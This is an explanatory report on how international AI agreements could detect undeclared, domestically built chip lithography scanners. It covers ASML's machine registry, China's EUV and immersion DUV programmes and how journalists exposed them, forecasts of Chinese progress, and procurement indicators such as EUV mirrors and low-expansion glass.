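# Detecting undeclared lithography machines that a country builds for itself

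## What a registry of ASML machines shows and what it misses

A lithography scanner prints the pattern of a computer chip onto silicon. The chips that train and run advanced AI need the finest patterns, and the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the scanners that can print them. People who draft international agreements on AI have therefore taken an interest in scanners as a point of control, because knowing where the machines are shows roughly who can make advanced chips. A registry of ASML's machines can show this only while the machines come from ASML, and it would miss the scanners that China is now building.

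### How a scanner works

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, thinly coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. The scanner projects the pattern for one layer of the chip from a plate called a mask onto the resist, shrinking it to a quarter of its size. A developer solution then washes away part of the resist, and other machines etch the bare silicon or fill the gaps with metal. The plant repeats this dozens of times to build up the chip. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and the alignment error is called overlay.

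The machine has four main parts. A light source supplies light of a single wavelength. The optics shape it into a narrow slit, direct it at the mask and focus the image on the wafer. A mask stage and a wafer stage move the mask and wafer through the slit in sync, with the mask moving four times as fast as the wafer. This scanning movement is why the machine is called a scanner.

Two kinds of scanner matter here, and they differ in the wavelength of light they use. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The older kind, immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), shines 193-nanometre laser light through glass lenses and then through a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. In one exposure it prints lines about 38 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light and can print lines about 13 nanometres wide.

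EUV lithography needed a different machine because air and glass both absorb EUV light. The whole light path runs in a vacuum, mirrors replace the lenses, and the mask is a mirror too. Each mirror carries dozens of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon and still loses about 30 per cent of the light, so only a few per cent reaches the wafer after ten or so reflections. To produce enough light, ASML's source fires a powerful laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each one into a plasma that emits light at the right wavelength. Few other industries buy mirrors or light sources of this kind, so purchases of them are one thing a searcher can look for.

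Multipatterning lets an older scanner make finer features than a single exposure allows. The plant can split a dense pattern across two or more masks and expose them in turn, so that the lines from one fall between the lines from another. Or it can print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film, then remove the lines and keep the film, which leaves twice as many lines. Both methods add steps, cost and defects, and splitting a pattern across masks also requires very precise alignment between exposures (overlay).

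Citing the Financial Times, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been testing an immersion scanner from the Chinese company Yuliangsheng and using it with multipatterning to make 7-nanometre-class chips. (The name refers to a generation of technology, not the size of anything on the chip.) The newspaper's sources thought the machine could in theory reach the 5-nanometre class, but with far fewer working chips per wafer. So a search only for EUV machines would miss a route to fairly advanced chips.

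### Why ASML can account for its EUV machines

No other company sells EUV scanners, so ASML's sales records cover every one that anyone has bought. The machines are also hard to move secretly. ASML (2023) said that one weighs 180,000 kilograms, has more than 100,000 parts, and takes 40 containers, 20 trucks and three fully loaded Boeing 747s to deliver.

According to the 2023 presentation, each machine's roughly 1,500 sensors and other systems produce about 4.5 terabytes of data a day. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* summarises an internal ASML presentation from 2026 that Bloomberg obtained. According to that presentation, scanners communicate with ASML continuously after delivery, so the company notices an interruption, a lost connection or odd behaviour. It also states that a customer cannot take a scanner apart, move it and set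 it up again without ASML's help.

Customers also depend on ASML for servicing. A stopped machine can cost a chip plant thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*, and the company's engineers use diagnostics to schedule repairs before a failure. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes an engineer in Chandler, Arizona, whose whole job is to keep customers' EUV machines running. An owner who cut ASML off would lose the data link, the spare parts and the people who know the machine, and probably couldn't keep it in production for long.

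A dispute in 2026 tested this record. The Netherlands, under American pressure, had blocked EUV sales to China since 2019. In April 2026 Washington proposed a law that would make allies match US export controls, and it named ASML's equipment. In June Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, Reuters) reports the company's reply that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one.

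ASML also circulated a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV system in ...". According to Tom's Hardware, it lists 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired, with none in China. SMIC once bought an EUV scanner, but it is still in the Netherlands.

These numbers come from ASML, by way of Bloomberg. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, later told an interviewer that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). That article, on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, repeats the June figures from the leaked document. An auditor could easily start by adding up the EUV sales that ASML publishes each quarter, which should total about 340.

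There is very little public evidence for the US accusation that an advanced ASML machine reached China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Officials who spoke anonymously declined to show any. The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML's top chip tools is in China* points out that ASML depends on its export licences and would have risked the whole company for one Chinese customer. China accounted for only 14 per cent of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. ASML's account is much more believable for whole, working scanners.

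The registry is less useful for retired machines and for parts. A retired machine in storage or in pieces sends no data, so for those 26 the registry is only as reliable as the paperwork on their disposal. A list of complete scanners also can't settle claims about parts. The anonymous officials fell back on such a claim, alleging exports of EUV-related equipment, including systems for transporting the machines. ASML's denial covers items "specially designed" for EUV, but not ordinary components or parts from DUV scanners.

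### Where the record stops

ASML's records cover only machines that it has sold, shipped, installed, serviced or received data from, so they would not include a scanner that a Chinese company builds for a Chinese plant. "None in China" can therefore be true of ASML's EUV machines while a Chinese-built EUV scanner is operating there. Tom's Hardware argues that nobody could assemble an EUV scanner from spare parts or by reverse engineering, but Shah and colleagues, reporting the same dispute, cite a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in China.

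Immersion DUV shows how such a gap opens. The Dutch government kept EUV out of China while ASML went on selling DUV machines there in quantity, as the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* complains. According to Fouquet, ASML held close to 100 per cent of the Chinese lithography market for almost thirty years, so a registry that included its DUV machines would until recently have covered nearly every scanner in the country. Domestic production can now only reduce that share. TrendForce, citing Reuters and The Information, reports that the state-backed Shanghai Aishengna group leads the production of domestic immersion scanners and that the programme aims for about five in 2026. That is few compared with ASML's sales, but ASML's records would not include any of them.

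Tighter export controls could make the registry less complete. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict both the sale of immersion scanners to China and the servicing of those already there. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, warns that a complete ban would push Chinese firms to develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious commercial interest in this claim, but each domestic scanner that replaces an ASML one means one fewer machine in the registry. Ending servicing would also end the visits through which ASML learns what has happened to the machines it sold.

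### What makes a scanner undeclared

No treaty today requires a state to report the scanners it builds. Export controls bind the sellers of machines and parts but place no duty on a country that makes its own, so China could secretly build an EUV scanner without breaking any international rule. For verification purposes, an undeclared scanner is one that an agreement requires a state to report and that the state has not reported. A secret scanner is therefore not necessarily undeclared. A publicly known scanner would be undeclared if the state left it out of a required report.

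The registry's coverage depends on what the agreement requires states to list. Wavelength is the simplest criterion. A rule on 13.5-nanometre light would cover every current type of EUV scanner and leave little room for dispute, but it would omit immersion DUV scanners, which SMIC already uses for multipatterning. A resolution limit could cover any printing method, but the drafters would have to specify whether it applies to a single exposure or the finished layer, because a 193-nanometre scanner that prints 38-nanometre lines in one exposure can print much finer lines in several. A limit loose enough to include all immersion scanners would also cover many machines that print ordinary chips for cars and phones.

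For DUV, overlay is the more useful measure because it separates scanners that can manage demanding multipatterning from those that cannot. But overlay measures performance, which engineers can improve with better sensors and software. A scanner that falls outside the rule at delivery could fall inside it a year later without any visible change.

If the duty to declare covers only production tools, a state can spend years perfecting a prototype EUV scanner in full compliance and declare it when it is nearly ready to make chips in volume. If the duty also covers prototypes, the drafters have to decide when a set of parts becomes a scanner. They could choose the first light from the source, the first pattern on a wafer or the first working chip, and years may separate these. They would also need to exempt the small EUV exposure set-ups that public laboratories use to test resist. The wider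 duty is harder to write but much more useful, because it gives the other parties grounds to object to an undeclared prototype early enough to make a difference.

### What the published proposals ask for

Of the draft agreements, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest on chip production. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, and proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Article VI requires a technical body to monitor all plants that make or might make AI chips, along with "key inputs to chip production", so that no one sets up an unmonitored supply chain. A plant that the body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Parties may sell or transfer equipment for making AI chips,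 even within their own borders, only with the consensus of an Executive Council that includes the United States and China. The Council may also cap yearly output. The commentary lists EUV machines among the inputs worth monitoring.

The draft does not clearly cover a home-built scanner. Delivery from a domestic toolmaker to a chip plant is a transfer and needs approval, but a laboratory that builds a scanner and keeps it has transferred nothing, and it is not a plant that makes AI chips. The draft defines the relevant machines as equipment "used to fabricate" AI chips, including lithography equipment, and leaves the full list to an annex, so a prototype that has printed only test patterns may not count. Article VIII restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI chips, so a state that secretly developed an EUV scanner would probably be in breach of some provision. But Article VI has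 no equivalent of the register in Article V, which requires each party to list its large clusters of AI chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where they exist, and to update the list every 90 days. Without a similar duty to list scanners, the discovery of a secret one would lead to a dispute over the draft's wording.

Earlier papers rely on the same narrow supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make advanced chips. Its method starts with either declarations and physical inspections or monitoring at the plants where the chips are made, then tracks the chips from there. It would miss chips from the start if they were made at an unknown plant with scanners the country had built itself.

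*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives more attention to plant inspections. Wasil and colleagues argue that an inspector who finds an EUV scanner can tell what kind of chip a plant can make, and that the number of lithography machines, or the floor area, sets an upper limit on how many chips it can make. They also suggest using customs data to track critical hardware across borders. They note that customs data would miss chips made domestically and that a state can hide manufacturing capacity from inspectors.

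Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight such proposals into categories. Three of the eight include inspections of chip plants, and two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. None of the eleven kinds of measure they list for controlling new chips is a register of scanners or a method for finding home-built ones. This omission does not worry them much. They write that covert plants cannot make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too complex and too large to build in secret, and they expect that to hold for some years. This argument weakens as agreements have to control smaller amounts of computing power, since fewer chips can be made in a smaller and simpler plant. Even then, they think hidden data centres would defeat inspectors before hidden chip plants did. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

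Their paper makes the claim in two sentences, and rough arithmetic shows how much it depends on the word "frontier". A wafer holds about sixty chips the size of Nvidia's H100, the unit used in these papers. Ten thousand of these chips would fill about the smallest data centre that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to pick out. Making them would take fewer than 200 wafers if every chip worked and perhaps a thousand if most failed. A large commercial plant processes that many in a day or two. A modest pilot line could also do it, given enough time and a supply of the special memory that AI chips need, so size offers less protection than it seems to when small numbers of chips matter.

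A state that builds its own scanners doesn't need a covert plant. It could install an undeclared machine in a well-known plant, and only someone who counted the scanners inside would find the extra one.

Koopmanschap and Barten also reason that work this large and complex could not stay hidden. A searcher can test that claim, though not whether China can master the engineering. For a scanner, whether it holds depends on whether the makers leave traces that outsiders can find before the first chips appear, in what they buy and publish, whom they hire and where they build.

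## How the known domestic lithography programmes came to light

Three Chinese scanner projects became public in 2025 and 2026, though the people running them had not announced them. No inspectorate was looking for them, so it was left to journalists to find them. The projects' dates give a rough measure of how long such work can stay hidden.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (18 December 2025) revealed China's EUV prototype to the public. According to two people familiar with the project, former ASML engineers had finished the machine in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, partly from second-hand ASML parts. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team could not match ASML's bus-sized machines and built a much larger one to get more power. It had produced EUV light but no working chips.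 The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

So the machine became public roughly nine to eleven months after it was completed. Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year drive for self-sufficiency in chips. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, dates serious EUV work from 2021, when Huawei took a central role in the domestic equipment industry. Some evidence of this work was public before the machine was reported. Reuters found eight patents on EUV light sources, filed in 18 months by a team under the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, and a recruitment call for lithography researchers that a state optics institute posted in March 2025. These records showed that people were working on the problem, but not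 that they had a machine.

Well-placed outsiders misjudged how far the work had got. In April 2025 Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, but the prototype probably existed by then. He may have meant a machine fit for production, in which case he could still be right. In September the Financial Times reported that SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker with reported links to Huawei, was investing in EUV lithography. Its sources said that work was at an early stage, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). The AI Futures Project could not establish whether SiCarrier's effort and the Shenzhen laboratory are one programme. If they are, those sources were about half a year behind.

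Huawei, which coordinates the work according to Reuters' sources, took longer to comment. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told international journalists in October 2026, almost ten months after the Reuters story, that China was developing its own EUV tools. Yu gave no timetable.

### The immersion scanners in Shanghai

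SMIC's trials of an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng became public in mid-September 2025, again through unnamed people. Even the state newspaper China Daily credited the Financial Times and its two anonymous sources, in Ma's *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (2025). A later Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), dates the first prototype tests to 2025, so the news came at most about nine months after the tests. Yuliangsheng itself dates from 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The AI Futures Project's only source for that date was a Baidu entry, which it could not open from outside China and asked readers to check.

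Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group stayed out of the news for almost three years. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with seven billion yuan (about a billion dollars) of registered capital. It has no website and has published nothing about its work. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people, that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. Reuters named Aishengna a day later, citing one person, and added details from company records. ASML's shares fell 8 per cent after the first report, so the news evidently surprised investors.

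Outsiders still disagree about the number of machines. The July reports described a plan for about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with deliveries still to come. On 30 July DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Reuters' source had placed Yuliangsheng's team inside Aishengna, whereas the Financial Times described Yuliangsheng as a company building its own machine. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed either account. The plan for 2026 is between five and 12 machines if both accounts describe one programme,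 but could be 17 if there are two.

### How long the secrets lasted

The table gives each lag from two starting points, because an agreement could require a state to report a programme when it begins or only when a machine runs.

| Programme | Work began | Machine running or under test | First public report | Lag from start of work | Lag from machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | 2019 to 2021 | Early 2025 | 18 December 2025, Reuters, two people who knew the project | About 4 to 6 years | 9 to 11 months |
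| Yuliangsheng immersion scanner | 2022 | 2025 | Mid-September 2025, Financial Times, two anonymous sources | About 3 years | Under 9 months |
| Aishengna immersion scanners | August 2023 | No published date | 27 July 2026, The Information, two people | 2 years 11 months | Unknown |

These lags are upper bounds on how long governments were unaware of the programmes, since an intelligence service with a source in the Shenzhen laboratory would have kept quiet about it. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies, so at least one service was watching the kind of people the prototype depended on. The American claim in 2026 that an ASML EUV scanner was operating in China may be a garbled report of the prototype, which contains ASML parts, but this is only a guess.

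The table also lists only projects that somebody found. If China has another scanner that nobody outside knows about, its lag is still growing, and the average lag of the known cases would be too short.

People talking to reporters exposed all three projects. Reporters rely mainly on human sources, so the record shows little about whether customs data, patents or satellite pictures would have revealed the projects sooner. It is also uncertain whether every source spoke against Beijing's wishes. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, who thinks China may publicise prototypes to persuade Washington that export controls are futile. A leak could serve the same purpose, though nothing in the reporting shows that these leaks did.

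The public learned of the Shenzhen prototype nine months after it was finished. The state's target and the insiders' estimate imply three to five years between the finished prototype and its first working chips, so the public would have two to four years' notice. It had much less notice of the immersion scanners. The first report of production came ten months after the first report of tests at SMIC.

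### False alarms and inflated claims

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the state's older scanner maker, has caused the most confusion. In December 2023 an online post announced that SMEE had built a scanner for the 28-nanometre generation, but the post soon disappeared. The AI Futures Project attributes the post to an SMEE shareholder, while Tom's Hardware attributes it to state media. According to Tom's Hardware, no plant has ever put the machine, the SSA/800, into service.

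The deletion doesn't show that the claim was false, since a censor would remove either a premature boast or a real secret. In 2026 SMEE said at the trade fair SEMICON China that its 28-nanometre immersion scanner was in the last stage of customer validation, according to a post on a Chinese finance site that TrendForce relays. In November DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that SMEE had shown a new generation of scanners and was moving towards volume production. The claim in the 2023 post may have been premature by a few years.

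A contract notice caused a smaller alarm in December 2025. TrendForce reported that China's science ministry had awarded a contract of about 110 million yuan for an SMEE scanner, the SSC800/10, and some people took the "800" to mean that this was the 28-nanometre machine. The contract specification showed that it was not, since it gives a resolution of 110 nanometres and an overlay of 15 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's best immersion scanner has an overlay of 2.5 nanometres.

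In March 2025 Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026. TrendForce's account of the reports described a light source that vaporises tin between electrodes and turns it into plasma with an electric discharge, whereas ASML uses a laser. According to Tom's Hardware, no first-hand source ever confirmed the schedule. But the rumour appeared around the time the Shenzhen prototype was completed, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology works on a similar discharge source. Someone may have heard about real work and attached a production date to it, so a searcher who dismissed the rumour because its dates were wrong might have missed a good lead.

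Tom's Hardware also mentions reports of a reverse-engineered prototype that uses an intercepted light source from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, and has produced no chips. Nobody has confirmed these reports either. They may describe the Shenzhen project, since that team salvages parts from old ASML machines, and counting the prototype as a second machine would require better evidence.

Some announcements exaggerate what real machines can do. The city of Hangzhou presented an electron-beam machine, Xizhi, with a line width of 8 nanometres, and Chinese media hailed it as a way round export controls. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, by the American think tank CSIS, explains that Xizhi draws the pattern directly on the wafer point by point, which is far too slow to mass-produce chips. CSIS also argues that Chinese firms and local governments have reason to overstate their progress because they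 compete for Beijing's recognition and money.

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled an EUV light source in October 2026, claiming that 90 per cent of its parts were Chinese and promising commercial use within three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives the source's output as 15 watts, while ASML's production sources deliver about 600. Ahn told Jo that Esol, a South Korean maker of EUV sources for inspection equipment, could truthfully announce that it had built a source using its own method and printed a pattern with it. So a company can produce EUV light, and even print a pattern with it, without building a scanner for chip production.

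Outside China, the American start-up Substrate is trying to build X-ray lithography machines, according to the AI Futures Project. Substrate is open about this goal, so its case is not much of a test of detection. But an agreement that covered only 13.5-nanometre light would not cover an X-ray scanner.

### Forecasts and the news of July 2026

The AI Futures Project wrote its June 2026 forecast with The Substrate, a publication that shares its name with the start-up. The forecast estimates when Chinese scanners will enter large-scale commercial use, first immersion machines capable of 7-nanometre production and then EUV machines capable of 5-nanometre production. It adds the number of years that ASML and its customers needed to a Chinese starting point, using two methods. One counts from the beginning of the whole industry's effort. The other matches today's Chinese machine to an old ASML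 model and adds the years that ASML took from there.

| Target | Years taken from the history of the industry or ASML | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, by industry | 30 (1988 to 2018) | 2002, SMEE's founding | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, by industry | 27 (1991 to 2018) | 2011, SMEE's first scanner with a 248-nanometre laser | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, by machine | 8 (2007 to 2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
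| Immersion DUV, by machine | 11 (2007 to 2018) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |
| EUV, by industry | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| EUV, by industry | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2021, Huawei's larger role | 2044 |
| EUV, by machine | 12 (2008 to 2020) | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, by machine | 14 (2006 to 2020) | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

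From these the group takes the mid-2030s as its starting point for immersion scanners and the late 2030s for EUV, both open to adjustment. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's dead ends, such as its use of xenon before tin, and they have former ASML staff, state money and increasingly capable AI to help them. But their suppliers are weaker than Zeiss and Trumpf were when ASML began, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to risk their output on domestic scanners.

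The method has only one precedent, and the result depends heavily on which machines the forecaster matches. The 2037 to 2039 range comes from matching the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which printed wafers at research centres. Tom's Hardware reports that the Shenzhen machine has not yet exposed a wafer. Reuters dates ASML's first working EUV prototype to 2001, and a match with that machine would give 2044. The industry count has the opposite weakness for immersion, because it starts from SMEE. Yuliangsheng, about three years after it was founded, had a scanner on trial at SMIC, though with foreign parts.

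When the July 2026 news broke, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, treated it as overturning the forecast made a month earlier. The headline misstates that forecast, whose range for immersion scanners begins in 2032. A plan for five machines that chipmakers must first validate also falls far short of large-scale commercial use. JP Morgan analysts made the same objection at the time, citing yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. In September SMIC still relied on ASML machines for production, and engineers were testing the Yuliangsheng scanner on less complex chips.

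The Financial Times' sources said in 2025 that mass production would start in 2027 at the earliest, so a first production run in 2026 is still a reason to favour the early end of the range.

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect Chinese immersion scanners in high-volume production within two to five years (2028 to 2031) and think EUV unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They place China about where ASML stood in 2004, which is further back than the AI Futures Project places it, but they expect immersion scanners sooner. Applying the AI Futures Project's machine method with China in 2026 matched to ASML in 2004 gives 2037 to 2040. UBS must either mean an easier milestone, probably one without the 7-nanometre requirement, or expect China to move much faster than ASML did.

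There is more agreement on EUV. Ahn said in April 2026 that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to reach high-volume manufacturing within ten years, according to The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and predicts "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project objects that ASML had pre-commercial machines from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's prediction could come true more than a decade before commercial production.

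These forecasts are all for commercial production, but under an agreement with low limits on computing power, domestic machines would be a concern much earlier. Suppose a state wanted ten thousand chips the size of an H100, which might take about a thousand wafers, and each wafer needed forty passes through an immersion scanner. One machine running at 33 wafers an hour, a tenth of the speed of ASML's best, would finish in about seven weeks, provided its overlay was good enough for 7-nanometre work, which nobody has yet shown for a Chinese scanner. For EUV, the insiders' date for a first working chip is 2030 and the government's is 2028, seven to eleven years before the AI Futures Project's range for commercial use by the machine method.

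## Watching purchases of mirrors, glass and other scanner parts

Anyone who builds a scanner in secret has to buy parts, materials and machine tools, some of them years before the machine prints anything. A procurement indicator is a purchase that suggests someone is building or running a scanner. Most purchases are poor indicators. For example, an EUV scanner contains about 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hose, but a searcher learns nothing from an order for either.

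A part is a good indicator of scanner building if it has four properties. Few companies make it, so a searcher has few sellers to ask. It has few other uses, so an order for it suggests that someone is building a scanner. Builders can't easily avoid the watched sellers by using a substitute. And a scanner needs it in a size or number that stands out from ordinary trade.

ASML's suppliers meet the first condition better than you would expect from their number. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) counts 5,000 suppliers, but lists only two for the mirrors (Zeiss and ASML's subsidiary Berliner Glas), two for the laser (Trumpf and ASML's subsidiary Cymer) and one for the vessel around the light source (the Dutch firm VDL). These parts are also hard to replace, because ASML develops them jointly with its suppliers. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and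 the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes how ASML and its suppliers refine a part's specification until the part works despite the heat, vibration and contamination around it. A rival builder can't order such a part from a catalogue and has to give the supplier a detailed specification, from which an experienced supplier can often guess what the part is for.

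### How an EUV mirror works

A lens would fail at 13.5 nanometres even if glass didn't absorb the light. At this wavelength almost every material has nearly the same refractive index as a vacuum, so a lens would hardly bend the light.

Most EUV light that hits an ordinary polished mirror head-on passes into the material. The boundary between a film of molybdenum and a film of silicon, the best practical pair at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, reflects only about 0.15 per cent of the light. A multilayer mirror has dozens of these boundaries, spaced so that their reflections reinforce one another.

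Light that reflects off the second pair of films travels further than light that reflects off the first, because it has to go down through the first pair and back up. If the extra distance is one wavelength, the crests of the two waves coincide. For a pair of thickness d, light of wavelength λ and an angle θ from the perpendicular, this condition, known as Bragg's law, is roughly

2d cos θ = λ

For light arriving head-on, it gives a thickness of 6.75 nanometres. The best thickness is slightly larger because the wavelength is slightly longer inside the films. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) gives an optimum of 3.00 nanometres of molybdenum and 3.93 of silicon, or 6.93 in all.

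When waves are in step, their heights add, and brightness is proportional to the square of the height, so ten equal reflections are a hundred times as bright as one. Boundaries that each reflect very little light can therefore reflect most of it together. Reflection stops increasing after 40 to 50 pairs of films, a stack about 300 nanometres thick, because the upper films have already reflected or absorbed nearly all the light.

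Absorption also limits the peak. A perfect mirror of this kind would reflect about 72 per cent of the light, by the same 2026 calculation. Real mirrors do slightly worse because molybdenum and silicon mix where they meet. In *Optics and Multilayer Coatings for EUVL Systems*, a 2008 book chapter from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, Soufli, Bajt and colleagues put the best measured result at 70 per cent. Those mirrors had extra films, some of boron carbide, to keep the two materials apart.

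If each of n mirrors reflects a share R of the light, the share that reaches the wafer is R to the power n. A scanner has about 11 reflections, from the collector at the light source, the mirrors that shape the beam, the mask and six projection mirrors. At 70 per cent per mirror, 2 per cent of the light reaches the wafer. McCarthy's *Multilayer Coating Shows Atomic Precision* describes an early American prototype with nine reflections, which would pass 4 per cent. At 65 per cent per mirror, 11 reflections pass only 0.9 per cent, so a builder with these slightly worse mirrors needs a light source more than twice as strong to expose wafers at the same rate.

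The mirrors must also have an almost perfect shape. Under a common rule in optics, the errors of a whole system may distort the light wave by at most a fourteenth of its wavelength, which is 0.96 nanometres here. If the errors of six projection mirrors are independent, each mirror may contribute 0.39 nanometres, which is the total divided by the square root of six. A bump on a mirror counts twice, because it changes the light's path on the way in and again on the way out. That leaves 0.2 nanometres for errors in the mirror's surface, roughly the width of an atom. Soufli and colleagues, who make this calculation, add that chip production may need a stricter rule, which would lower the limit to 0.06 nanometres. According to ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age*, if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

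### Glass that hardly expands

A mirror warms as it absorbs the light it doesn't reflect. Glass expands as it warms, by its expansion coefficient times its length times the temperature rise. The table gives the expansion of a mirror half a metre wide that warms by one degree.

| Material | Expansion per degree, in millionths | Growth of a half-metre mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary window glass | About 9 | 4,500 nanometres |
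| Fused silica | About 0.5 | 250 nanometres |
| Zerodur, widest tolerance | Within 0.1 of zero | Up to 50 nanometres |
| ULE, standard grade | Within 0.03 of zero | Up to 15 nanometres |
| Zerodur, tightest tolerance | Within 0.007 of zero | Up to 3.5 nanometres |

Zerodur is a glass-ceramic from the German company SCHOTT, which sells it in several tolerance grades. ULE (ultra-low expansion) is a glass from the American company Corning. Ohara and AGC in Japan make similar materials.

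Even expansion across a mirror's whole width does little harm because the scanner can correct for it. Uneven heating is worse because it raises a bump. If part of a mirror ten centimetres thick warms by one degree, that part rises by 900 nanometres if the mirror is made of window glass and by 0.7 nanometres if it is made of the best Zerodur. The tolerance is 0.2 nanometres, so the temperature of even the best Zerodur must be kept steady to about a third of a degree.

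Builders therefore can't just order the glass from a catalogue. Soufli and colleagues advise them to work closely with the supplier and choose a material whose expansion passes through zero at the mirror's working temperature, using 30 degrees Celsius as an example. The expansion must also be uniform throughout the block. Corning's *Ultra-Low Expansion Glass* describes a separate grade, ULE 7973, for EUV masks and optics. Inspectors can learn much more about a buyer from an order for that grade, or for glass whose expansion passes through zero well above room temperature, than from an order for low-expansion glass in general. Mask blanks use the same kind of glass in much smaller pieces.

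### Machines that shape, coat and measure the mirrors

The mirror maker grinds and polishes the blank, then repeatedly measures the surface and corrects it until the shape is right. An interferometer measures the surface by combining light reflected from the mirror with a reference wave, and a computer turns the resulting fringes into a map of surface heights. A small tool then passes over the mirror, moving slowly where the map shows a bump and quickly elsewhere. The last corrections can use ion-beam figuring, in which a beam of ions knocks atoms off the surface without mechanical contact. Reimann (2023), in slides from Zeiss, presents polishing, ion-beam figuring and measurement as a single cycle.

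The number of mirrors a factory can produce depends heavily on measurement. Soufli and colleagues report that their laboratory's interferometer was accurate to better than 0.25 nanometres, which the laboratory needed to confirm that a mirror met the tolerance. Peter Kürz of Zeiss says in World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon* that more than 1,000 scientists and technicians work on making and measuring the company's EUV mirrors, and that Zeiss measures the newest ones in a vacuum.

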